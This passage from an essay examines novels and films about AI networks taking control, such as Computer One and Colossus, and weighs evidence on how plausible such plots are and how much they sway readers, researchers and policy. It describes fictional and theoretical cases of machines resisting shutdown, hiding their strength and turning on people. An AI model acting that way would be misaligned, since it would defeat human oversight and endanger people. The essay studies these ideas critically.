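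Readers most need the evidence Currie asks for when they want to learn what people or machines are actually like. They need less of it to follow what would happen *if* certain things were true. De Smedt and De Cruz discuss Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), in which a former penal colony on the Moon gets by with customs instead of laws. Real-world libertarians have to explain what should happen to wealth that somebody's ancestors gained through slavery or looting. Heinlein's colonists hardly have this problem, because they or their grandparents arrived recently as convicts. The novel may show how such a society could work if everyone started equal, but a reader who wants to apply it to an actual country has to notice that assumption.

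Even a false premise can lead to a useful question. In Jack Vance's *The Languages of Pao* (1958), a ruler's adviser creates castes of warriors, engineers and merchants by teaching each a specially designed language. The theory that language determines thought to this extent is probably wrong, as De Smedt and De Cruz say, but the book still raises the question of whether a government should be allowed to try to shape people's thinking this way. Similarly, the biology in *Computer One* is poor, but a reader can reject all of it and still want to know who could switch the network off.

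Uckelman (2024) points out in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology* that philosophers have mostly discussed finished stories, and argues that writing a story is itself a way of doing philosophy. Lifland and his co-authors learned something when they couldn't write the happy ending they wanted, though what they learned may have been about the limits of their own imagination.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

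When a writer adds a detail to a story, the story becomes less likely to be true, or at best stays equally likely. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because A also happens in every case where A and B both happen. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people regularly judge the other way round, and called the error the conjunction fallacy.

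In their most famous test, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent of the students chose it. When another 60 students could bet an imaginary $10 on one or the other, 56 per cent still chose the worse bet. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent made the mistake.

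The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman considered this and asked a new group to rate each statement separately from 1 to 9. The feminist bank teller still scored higher, at 5.6 against 3.5 for the bank teller. Money does seem to reduce the error. Charness, Karni and Levin (2009), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, repeated the test with mild incentives and found that significantly fewer people got it wrong, but novel readers have no such incentive.

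In the tests that most resemble fiction, Tversky and Kahneman described an event to some people and the same event with a possible cause to others. Nobody saw both versions, so the wording of one couldn't affect how people read the other.

| Event in 1983 | Who judged it | Average estimate for the event alone | Average estimate with a cause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 245 students | 2.2% | 3.1% (an earthquake in California causes the flood) |
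| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 115 people at a forecasting conference | 0.14% | 0.47% (Russia also invades Poland) |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 per cent | The same 115 people | 0.22% | 0.36% (oil prices also rise dramatically) |

Most of the people at the conference were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still rated an invasion and a diplomatic break together as more than three times as likely as a break for any reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people naturally judge how likely the break would be if the invasion had happened, and that this fairly high figure raises their estimate for both events together.

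Another test shows how much the error depends on a causal link. Of 115 students, 58 per cent thought that a man chosen at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question gave the age of a different man, which could not explain the heart attack, the error rate fell to 29 per cent.

Adding a motive has the same effect. Students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation. Half of them judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee, and the other half judged how likely it was that he had killed an employee to stop the employee from talking to the police. The killing with a motive ranked higher, even though the first description covers a killing for any reason, including that one. Tversky and Kahneman found that the effect is strongest when the motive is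 reasonable and fairly likely but does not come to mind unprompted.

Collins's instruction to self-repair fits that description rather well. Few people would think of it themselves, and once he has explained it, the extermination makes more sense. So a reader of *Computer One* may well find the network's attack more likely than they did before reading. The experiments suggest that this would happen even if the explanation were bad.

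Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible. But they warned that judging probability by scenarios makes an outcome that needs a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways.

### Ten steps and ten plots

Suppose that a plot has ten steps and that each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. A reader who considers the steps one at a time will find every one of them likely. But the chance of the whole plot is

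0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 per cent. The reader should bet heavily against it.

Now suppose that there are ten plots of this kind, each with different steps but the same ending, in which people lose control. If the plots are independent, so that the success or failure of one reveals nothing about the others, the chance that none of them happens is

(1 − 0.107)^10 ≈ 0.32,

which leaves a chance of about 68 per cent that at least one does. Somebody could therefore be right to disbelieve each of ten novels and still be wrong to feel safe.

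Treating the plots as independent is unrealistic because writers reuse the same steps. In most of these plots, somebody builds a very capable system, gives it power over something people need, and fails to install a working off switch. If any of these steps never happens, most of the plots can't happen either. The total falls quickly as the ten plots share more steps.

| Steps that all ten plots share | Chance that at least one plot happens |
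|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| 1 | 61% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 9 | 13% |
| All 10 | 10.7% |

The last row describes a single plot that ten people have written. Dependence can also raise the total above 68 per cent, if each plot tends to happen when the others don't. For example, a precaution against one kind of accident might make another kind more likely.

The total also depends heavily on the assumption that each step has an 80 per cent chance, and nobody can tell whether the right figure for a step in a novel is 70 per cent or 90. If each step has a 70 per cent chance, one plot has a 2.8 per cent chance and ten independent plots have a 25 per cent chance between them. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the figures are 35 and 99 per cent.

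A sceptic may conclude that any particular story is probably wrong, and that the most detailed ones are the least likely to come true in full. That doesn't make the ending unlikely, because it may come about in some way that nobody has written down. Someone who is worried about AI may conclude that a hole in one plot doesn't make the ending much less likely, but she can't treat a large number of novels as evidence of danger. Her opponents could write just as many in which people keep control. Ten independent plots of that kind, each with ten steps that are 80 per cent likely, would also give their ending a 68 per cent chance. The two endings can't both happen, yet their chances would add up to at least 136 per cent, so at least one set of assumptions must be wrong.

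Arguing about the steps the plots share would be more useful. If all ten plots need a network that can run without people, and the chance of anybody building one is 10 per cent, then the chance that at least one of the plots comes true is at most 10 per cent, however much their other steps differ.

### Invented events as evidence

When Eliezer Yudkowsky, who much later co-wrote the story of Sable, raised the subject of advanced AI, people used to mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) argues that they were wrongly relying on fictional evidence, which means treating an invented event as if it had happened somewhere, and so as a reason for belief. For example, when he says "suppose we build a very smart AI", they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*,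 as if they were citing history. They do this even though they don't believe the films are true, and nobody hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.

Yudkowsky once treated fiction as evidence himself. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would make people much cleverer, somebody cited a traveller in one of Vinge's novels who has the most advanced technology but doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky indignantly replied that the man had lost most of his hardware, then realized that neither the man nor the hardware existed. He could have said that Vinge chose to write the character that way, which might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

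One of Yudkowsky's objections is that a storyteller can't express uncertainty, because the author has to choose what happens even when the characters don't know. To show that a story that tried to do so would be unreadable, he wrote a scene whose hero boards an alien ship with a weapon that has a 30 per cent chance of being a titanium sword, a 20 per cent chance of being an iron crowbar and a 45 per cent chance of being a black discus, with the remaining 5 per cent covering outcomes too minor to list. *AI 2027* partly gets round the problem by using notes to describe alternatives to the events in its story.

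He also objects to starting the discussion with a story. Suppose ten yes-or-no questions would settle what a future AI will be like. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. Answering eight of the questions leaves only four possibilities, so nearly all the work is in narrowing the possibilities that far. A person who begins by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one possibility out of 1,024 without answering any of the questions, and ruling it out still leaves 1,023. But he thinks the worst harm is that people who rely on a novelist's imagination stop using their own.

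His criticism applies less well to people who mention a story as shorthand for an argument. "Remember the technician in Leinster" is a quick way of saying that dependence makes a shutdown disruptive, and that argument would be just as good without the story. A reader can tell the two uses apart by taking away the story and checking whether any reason is left. "Didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?" fails this test because its only support is the film.

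### What makes a good story

Some kinds of disaster are also much easier to write about than others. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom supposes that people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films, television and novels. If so, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, which he calls "good-story bias". He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with nothing to replace it. Such a film wouldn't be much fun to watch, but the event may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat an army of robots.

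Most plots need an opponent, and it helps if the audience can understand the opponent's motive. Ellison's AM hates people for what they did to it, and Colossus has views on how they should live. A badly specified instruction is harder to turn into a character, which may be why Collins added a rivalry between species, even though a maintenance fault could have driven the plot alone. Forster managed without a villain, though in a short story rather than a novel.

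The two sides also have to be fairly evenly matched, because a fight that one side could win at once would be too short for a novel. Hogan sends trained soldiers against his network, and Collins gives Yakuda's team time to write a supervirus while the network destroys every other living thing. Somebody usually survives, if only because the last chapter needs characters. Someone who has read many of these novels may expect a real loss of control to come with an obvious enemy and a chance to fight back. It might look more like a gradual decline that people get used to, as they do with the smelly bathwater in Forster's story.

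Bostrom's remedy for good-story bias is to give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. He thinks this might raise the estimated total risk of human extinction, because there may be many dull ways to die out that nobody has filmed. He is right to be cautious about this, because fiction also leaves out dull successes, such as engineers finding a fault in a power network and limiting what the software is allowed to do. Someone who corrects for the bias should consider such successes more likely too, and can't tell from the bias alone which correction is larger.

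### Minds greater than the author's

Even a novelist with no audience to please may be unable to portray a mind greater than human accurately. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge expected technology to produce such a mind within thirty years. He thought science fiction writers had been the first to feel the effect. Those who tried to work out carefully what technology might do had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because their best efforts soon led to something they could not know. His argument implies that no author can write a mind greater than their own, though he did not state this as a rule. If an author could work out everything such a mind would do, the author would be as clever as it was.

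Vinge's distinction between "weakly" and "strongly" superhuman minds shows how far this limit reaches. A weakly superhuman mind thinks like a person but much faster. Novelists can imitate this quite well, because they can spend a month on a plan that the machine makes in a second, ask experts, and revise earlier chapters. They also control everything else in the story, so the plan works. A strongly superhuman mind would think better as well as faster. Vinge asks whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence had really been about the weak kind.

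An author who needs a strongly superhuman machine therefore has to assert its intelligence without showing its reasoning. Williams has Prime Intellect discover new physics in under a minute, and the reader has to accept the result. Jones has his two computers exchange theories that no human can follow, so he doesn't have to write them out. Otherwise, the machine's plans are ones a clever person could have thought of, and another clever person in the story can usually find a way to spoil them. This is another reason the fights in these books look fair, and it makes them a poor guide to a fight with something much cleverer than a person.

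The limit matters less when the machine wins by some other means, as Colossus does with its missiles, because an author can get such a plot right without being cleverer than his readers.

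## Do readers change their minds about AI after such stories?

Tversky and Kahneman's volunteers rated an event as more likely after reading one sentence about its cause. Readers spend hours with a novel, but they know that its events didn't happen. Psychologists have tested short texts, films and radio dramas about subjects such as crime, illness and prejudice, and found that these stories usually change beliefs about the real world by a modest amount. Fewer experiments concern AI, and these mostly use articles, warnings or survey questions. None of these experiments used *Computer One* or another novel about a network, so any conclusion about such books is inferred from shorter and rather different material.

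### Absorbed readers

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) tried to measure transportation, the absorption in a story that De Smedt and De Cruz count as an advantage of fiction. They wrote a questionnaire of fifteen statements, such as "I found my mind wandering while reading the narrative", and added up the answers.

Their first three experiments used "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story they adapted from a true account in Sherwin Nuland's book *How We Die*. A student takes her little sister Katie to a shopping mall, where a psychiatric patient stabs Katie to death. A reader could easily conclude that malls are dangerous and that hospitals should keep such patients indoors, though the story never argues for either claim.

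In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half of the readers thought such killings were more common than the less absorbed half did. The gap was about 0.43 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers vary). In a repeat with 274 students, it was about 0.31. If answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise the share of people who agree with a statement from 50 to about 62 per cent.

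In another experiment, 69 students read the story and circled anything that seemed false. The more absorbed readers circled about 4 things on average, and the others circled 10 or 11. In a review of later research, Green and Appel (2024) still list reduced resistance to persuasion among the possible results of absorption. An absorbed reader might finish *Computer One* without asking why the network kills the plants.

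Green and Brock told some readers that the story came from an Ohio newspaper and others that it came from a fiction magazine. The label generally made no difference to how absorbed they were or to what they believed afterwards. In the experiment with 274 students, they told a third group that the story was a doctor's dream, and it persuaded that group about as much as the newspaper group. But in the first experiment, 32 of the 97 students could not correctly say afterwards whether they had read fact or fiction, so many of them may have ignored the label.

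Another weakness of comparing absorbed and less absorbed readers is that their existing beliefs may affect how absorbed they become. Someone who already fears crime, for example, may find a story about a murder more gripping. Green and Brock checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption.

Green and Brock dealt with both problems in a fourth experiment, with 258 students and a different story, in which a boy and his dog, both hungry, drift on an iceberg. Neither eats the other, and a pilot rescues them. Before reading, each student circled whether the story was fact or fiction, and the researchers gave the correct answer. Some students then read normally, while others had to look for words too hard for a fourth grader, which made the story less absorbing. Two control groups read an unrelated story or no story at all.

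On a seven-point scale of beliefs about loyalty and friendship, the control groups averaged 4.50, the students looking for hard words 4.65 and the ordinary readers 4.86. The label still made no difference. The story therefore changed beliefs, and more so when people could get absorbed in it. However, most people already think well of loyalty, and it may be harder to persuade them of something they have never considered, such as the danger of an instruction to self-repair.

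Absorption also depends on the text. Green and Brock wrote a version of the mall story in which Katie merely gets the giggles while a clown blows bubbles, and readers found it much less absorbing. Critics complained that the characters in *Computer One* keep lecturing, and this lecturing may also make the novel less persuasive.

### How large is the effect?

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, pooled 37 studies of beliefs, with 7,376 participants, and found a correlation of 0.17 between exposure to a story and beliefs that agree with it. That is equivalent to a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. The correlation was 0.19 for attitudes, 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour, though only five studies measured behaviour. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results on whether it matters that a story is fiction.

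*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) analysed 77 newer experimental comparisons with 24,380 participants. The comparisons covered film, television, radio and podcasts, but no printed stories. In the 63 that compared a story with no message or an unrelated one, the average persuasive effect was 0.236 standard deviations. The effect was much weaker in the field, where people watch or listen in something like ordinary life, than in a laboratory.

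| Where people met the story | Average effect, in standard deviations | Share who agree afterwards, if 50% would have agreed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.322 | 63% |
| Online | 0.276 | 61% |
| Field | 0.112 | 54% |
| All settings | 0.236 | 59% |

The last column again assumes a bell curve. The field and online estimates are also uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Rahmani and colleagues found little sign that journals had inflated the averages by publishing only the successes. They also found that programmes made to entertain changed people about as much as programmes made to teach, so a thriller writer with no message might still influence the audience.

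Printed stories may be less persuasive than audio or video. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication*, a meta-analysis of 25 health studies with 9,330 participants, reports an overall correlation of only 0.063 between narrative and persuasion. Audio and video stories had a significant effect, but printed ones did not. However, Green and Brock's stories were also in print and did change beliefs. The results for printed health stories also may not apply to novels that people choose to read.

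All these figures compare a story with no story, but anyone who wants to warn the public about AI also needs to know whether a story works better than a plain argument with the same content. Rahmani and colleagues found only 14 such comparisons. On average, stories did better by 0.231 standard deviations, but the plausible range ran from −0.133 to 0.595, so stories could be no more effective than arguments, or even less effective. For beliefs alone, the estimated advantage was close to zero (0.008). *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, another meta-analysis of health messages, found that statistics had more effect on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more effect on intentions.

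Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people want to watch them. Hardly anyone reads a paper on instrumental goals for fun, whereas a good thriller can sell millions of copies. If a paper persuades half of its 100 readers, a film that persuades one viewer in a hundred needs only 5,000 viewers to persuade as many people. But none of the studies they analyzed compared a story with an argument while letting people choose neither, so none of them measured this advantage.

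### False facts

People also pick up incidental information from stories. *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003) reports three experiments in which volunteers read short stories containing information about the real world and then took a general knowledge test. The volunteers used what they had read to answer the questions, which helped them when the information was true.

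Fiction also misled readers when its information was false, and later researchers found this hard to prevent. *Learning errors from fiction* (2006) describes three attempts. Warning students that the stories contained errors did not help, and neither did making the stories easier to read so that students could pay more attention to the content. A third method reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. According to *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013), false information misled people as often about facts they had already known as about facts they had not, even when they had earlier answered correctly with the highest confidence. *Ironic Effects of Drawing Attention to Story Errors* (Eslick, Fazio and Marsh, 2011) calls the effect robust. Marsh helped to discover it, so confirmation by unconnected researchers would be stronger evidence.

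Yakuda bases part of his theory on Lorenz's account of aggression. Someone who read *Computer One* years ago might now remember that account as established biology and have forgotten where it came from. But the experiments tested separate, quiz-style facts, and picking up a wrong fact about animals is very different from accepting a chain of reasoning about networks.

Knowing a subject may not protect readers from being persuaded by a story about it. In 1997 Deborah Prentice and colleagues found that a story persuaded students less when it was set at their own university, where they knew more and had more reason to think critically. But *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (Appel and Richter, 2007) reports that later experiments failed to reproduce the difference and found that stories persuaded people wherever they were set. It also cites a 2004 study by Green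 in which stories persuaded people both with and without experience of the subject. So the engineer who was too frightened to reopen *Computer One* may be less unusual than he seems.

### Does the effect fade?

Appel and Richter gave 81 people either a story with true and false claims about real subjects or a control story, then tested some immediately and others two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect on readers' beliefs at first and a larger one after two weeks. Readers tested immediately were less sure of their beliefs, but those tested two weeks later were as certain as usual.

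Psychologists call this growth a sleeper effect. A reader at first discounts a claim because it comes from a story, but later remembers the claim and forgets the source. If this is right, readers of *Computer One* are least likely to discount its claims once they have half forgotten that they read them in a novel.

The experiment was small, with about 20 people in each group if Appel and Richter divided them evenly. They tested some people immediately and different people after two weeks. *Our House of Cards*, a paper on political fiction, cites a second study from 2011 as evidence that fiction's effect on beliefs grows over time, but adds that nearly all research on the subject has looked only at the short term.

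Rahmani and colleagues found no significant difference between immediate effects (0.268 standard deviations on average) and delayed ones (0.199). But these figures come largely from different studies with different stories. In studies that measured both, the effect almost always shrank over time. This may be compatible with Appel and Richter's finding, since they tested factual claims, which a reader can remember without the story, whereas many of the studies in the meta-analysis tested attitudes such as prejudice. It would be unwise to assume that the fear a novel causes keeps growing after the reader finishes it.

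### Fear of AI and belief in it

A reader who finishes *Computer One* might be more afraid of networks, think a takeover more likely, understand better how one could happen, or want the government to act. These effects can occur separately. A film can terrify people who consider its plot impossible, and an engineer can understand exactly how a system might fail and still expect it to work.

Surveys find a good deal of fear about AI but don't show where it comes from. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked a representative sample of British people about eight common ideas of what AI will do, four hopeful and four frightening. The ideas about automation were the best known. Only 42 per cent could give a plausible definition of AI, and 25 per cent thought it meant robots. They may have got that impression from films or from news reports about car factories.

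The UK government's *Public attitudes to data and AI* survey reports that a third of people use chatbots at least once a month and that more people now say they understand AI. Yet a growing proportion expect it to do society more harm than good, and "scary" is among the words people commonly use for it. If films were frightening people mainly because they knew little about AI, their fear should have fallen as they learned more. But experience may have given them new worries, for example about their jobs, so the survey doesn't rule out an influence from fiction.

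To test whether a text changes beliefs about AI, researchers have to decide at random who reads it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes such an experiment with AI experts. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Each expert read one of four passages: a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook; an older warning by Bill Joy about several technologies; a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner; or a magazine article about AI that mentioned no such dangers.

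This tests whether some texts affect experts more than others. It is less suited to testing whether scenarios persuade better than arguments, because the passages differ in author, date and content as well as form. If Aschenbrenner's readers became more worried than Joy's, the reason might be that his arguments are better. A fairer test would present the same premises once as an essay and once as a story. Collins's Prospect essay and his novel *Computer One* are almost exactly such a pair, since they make much the same case. An experimenter would only need to shorten the novel.

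*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) tests whether describing machines as if they were people, as novelists and journalists do, changes readers' opinions. Volunteers read about language models or recommendation systems in text that either used such descriptions or avoided them. Another group read "Doomsday" articles about severe, large-scale risks, so that the researchers could check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all. Without this check, a finding that wording made no difference could mean either that wording is unimportant or that the experiment was too weak to detect its effect.

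### Understanding how things go wrong

Researchers seem to have studied understanding the least of the four effects. Marsh's general knowledge questions come closest to measuring it, but they test only whether people remember a fact. Green and Brock's true-or-false questions about Katie's age and the name of her attacker only checked that students had read the story.

A test of understanding would have to ask readers about an unfamiliar case. After reading *Computer One*, for instance, they could consider two programs that maintain a data centre. One keeps a list of discs and replaces those that fail, and the other can make plans and control the doors. Readers who have understood how self-repair could lead to self-defence should worry more about the second, while those who have learned only that computers are dangerous might worry equally about both. Both groups would probably get the same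 score on a survey of fear.

The difference matters for policy because readers who understand how control is lost can ask for programs with a narrow scope and an off switch, instead of only asking for fewer computers out of a general fear of them.

### Support for a policy

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots". The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter explain in an article for Good Authority that the campaigners borrow images from popular culture to attract attention, but that nobody had really tested whether science fiction helps their argument. Young and Carpenter tested this in a survey experiment, published in 2018 as *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* They asked about 1,000 people for their views on the weapons and about the science fiction films they had seen. Some people answered the film questions first, which reminded them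 of the films before they gave their views on the weapons.

According to a result quoted by the entertainment website Bleeding Cool, people who had seen many such films were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger when they were asked about the films first. However, this reminder affected only the most devoted fans.

The link between watching films and opposing the weapons may exist only because people who already distrust machines are more likely to enjoy science fiction. Suppose that films change nobody's mind, and that 200 people in a group of 1,000 distrust machines. Half of those 200 like science fiction, but only a tenth of the other 800 do. Of the 180 fans, 100 (56 per cent) distrust machines, compared with 100 (12 per cent) of the 820 other people. The fans are therefore more than four times as likely to distrust machines.

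Varying the order of the questions avoids this problem if the order was random. But this comparison tests the effect of remembering films, possibly years later, rather than of seeing them. The result also appears only among the keenest fans, who are a fraction of the sample, so it could more easily be due to chance. It gives the campaigners little reason to expect the phrase "killer robots" to win over people who don't already like such films.

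*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes a way to make a story more personal. Some volunteers wrote about how a distant policy risk might affect their own lives, while an AI system suggested text they could accept or reject. Others read a fixed story. The risks felt closer to the volunteers who wrote their own stories, but whether this changed the policies they supported depended on the subject. In the first study, which concerned science funding, some volunteers said they had concentrated on their own predicament rather than the policy. A reader of *Computer One* could likewise worry about Yakuda's burns and not consider who should be able to shut down a power station.

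A story can also win support for something its author never proposed. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian fiction, such as *The Hunger Games*, made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments did not find the loss of trust in politicians or the sense of powerlessness that many people had assumed such fiction causes. This is a problem for writers about runaway networks, because their heroes generally turn to sabotage after official bodies fail them. A reader might conclude that computer networks need an off switch, or that destroying them is justified.

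In Britain, a story may win little new support for AI regulation. *UK Compass*, which draws on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 adults, reports that the public already overwhelmingly favours more active regulation of AI. If a film only strengthened that opinion, surveys taken before and after it might show no change. It would be more useful to ask viewers what they want the regulator to do.

### Choosing a book and finishing it

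In most of these experiments, researchers choose what participants read or watch, and participants have little reason to stop halfway. Random assignment is the best way to find out how a story affects the average volunteer, but that person would never have bought *Computer One*. Its readers chose it, probably because they already liked science fiction or worried about computers. The book might affect them more, as the reminder did in Young and Carpenter's survey, or less, because they had come across the ideas before.

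Unlike nine pages about a shopping mall, a whole novel also gives the author room to answer objections and readers time to think of new ones. Readers may discuss it with friends between chapters, or give up partway through. A short text can't reproduce this, and neither can a two-hour film, whose viewers can't stop to check an argument. A proper study would give several hundred people a novel and several hundred others a different novel of the same length, then question both groups some months later. This would be slow and expensive, and many participants would not finish the book.

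### Do stories about extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics object that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts from the harm it already does, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The Zurich research network DIZH reports that they ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Even after reading dramatic warnings, people remained very concerned about present problems. In a post reproduced in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes says participants consistently prioritized current threats over what she calls "sci-fi doom".

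The result makes sense if worry isn't a fixed quantity. A person who hears that her house may flood still minds that the roof leaks. Hoes said in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" draw attention away from present ones. The qualification matters because newspapers have limited space and ministers have limited time, so coverage or meetings about extinction can displace those about biased hiring software. Experiments on individual readers can't show how editors and ministers make these choices.

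They also can't show that spending hours reading a novel would have the same effect as a brief warning. The nearest evidence on longer stories comes from Rahmani and colleagues, who looked separately at how important people consider an issue. They found only four studies, with an average effect of 0.163 standard deviations and a range that included zero. Those studies tested whether a story makes its own subject seem more important. To be a distraction, a story would also have to make some other subject seem less important.

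Campaigners may have the opposite problem, that stories about extinction don't move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such warnings have not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and don't see how the warnings relate to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Several of them work for advocacy groups, so they have a practical interest in what gets people to act, which is a separate question from which risk is greatest.

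If readers need a story to connect with their own lives, some network stories have an advantage over others. Few readers can imagine a machine filling the atmosphere with radioactivity, but most have had trouble with the hot water, as Vashti does in "The Machine Stops".

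## Have these stories influenced research, policy or AI systems?

Experiments on volunteers measure how a story affects the average person. Some readers and viewers matter more because they design computers or sign laws. Researchers can't randomly choose which of them read a novel or see a film, so the evidence about them consists of dates, citations and what people said afterwards. Companies train AI systems on huge collections of text that include fiction and discussion of it. The effect of stories on these systems is easier to study because researchers can change the text and train again.

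### Which ideas appeared first in fiction?

In Muehlhauser's timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, most of the ideas that appeared first in fiction are about what machines might do to people. In *R.U.R.*, robots exterminate humankind. Williamson's humanoids ruin people's lives by obeying an instruction to protect them, and Ryan's P-1 hides its strength until it is ready. Scientists were the first to suggest how machines might become so capable. In 1949 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines above a certain level of complexity could build others more complex than themselves. In 1951 Turing expected thinking machines to surpass people before long, and in 1959 Good described an "explosion" in which machines design better machines. This division makes sense because novelists need a disaster and can take the machine's intelligence for granted, while mathematicians can study machines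 that reproduce without needing anything to go wrong.

Muehlhauser noticed that Bostrom's term "perverse instantiation" fits Williamson's earlier story "With Folded Hands", but this doesn't show that Bostrom got the idea from it.

The timeline includes neither "The Machine Stops" nor *Computer One*. It lists only ideas that were new, and by 1993 Ryan had already imagined a program that tries to survive and gather resources, so Collins's novel might not have qualified even if researchers admired it. Omohundro's chess-playing robot resists being turned off for much the same reason as Computer One, but anyone who thinks about a machine with a goal could arrive at that reason independently, so the resemblance isn't evidence that researchers admired the novel.

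The influence of John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) is easier to establish because two researchers acknowledged it. The novel features a program called a tapeworm that spreads through a network. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, researchers at Xerox, wrote programs that spread across idle office computers, called them worms, and credited Brunner in a 1982 paper. One night a damaged worm crashed machines all over the building, and the two men stopped it with an emergency signal they had prepared in advance. Collins later urged that the whole internet have an off switch ready before it was needed.

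As a boy, Tim Berners-Lee reportedly read Clarke's story about the telephone network. He went on to help connect the world's computers, so if the story influenced him, it was not as a warning.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" to illustrate how people who let machines run civilization may stop learning how to run it themselves. He argues that each generation has to learn these skills again, and that people are less likely to make the effort if machines have removed the need. The story makes this argument easier to picture and remember, but the argument doesn't rely on Forster's invented events.

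### I. J. Good and science fiction

I. J. Good is the clearest case of a researcher who took such fiction seriously. In a 1965 paper, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, which he thought was sometimes worth taking seriously. He later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the film that introduced HAL.

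Good had also anticipated some fiction. In a short 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that intelligent machines should communicate so closely that they act as one. He thought it would then be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several, which is roughly what Collins told his critics three decades later. Good also imagined that America and Russia might each build such a machine, and that the two could meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and would presumably decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote, and guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

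The plot of *Colossus*, which Jones published four years later, rests on the same merger, though he may never have seen Good's essay. Good thought the merger could lead to world government, and he wanted the United Nations to control the combined machine. He did not explain how it would control a machine that had just set foreign policy on its own. Jones's novel depicts what follows, and in it the machines start firing missiles.

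### Three cases from Washington

In June 1983 Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David. In the film, a teenager looking for computer games dials into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. In *Dark Territory* (2016), the journalist Fred Kaplan writes that Reagan described the plot at a White House meeting a few days later and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey looked into it and reported that the problem was much worse than the president thought. In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive, NSDD-145, on the security of government computers and communications.

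This is the strongest of the three cases because a specific question led to an answer and then to a policy. However, the account was written more than thirty years later, and the film's writers had consulted an expert, Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation engineer who had been warning about break-ins since 1967. The film made a president ask the question, which Ware's papers had not done. The government's security specialists answered it, and the directive that followed gave the National Security Agency a role in protecting civilian computers, which Congress cut back in 1987.

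The directive also dealt only with intruders, and not with the danger of giving a computer control of the missiles. Near the beginning of the film, the government does this against a general's advice, because some officers failed to launch the missiles in a drill.

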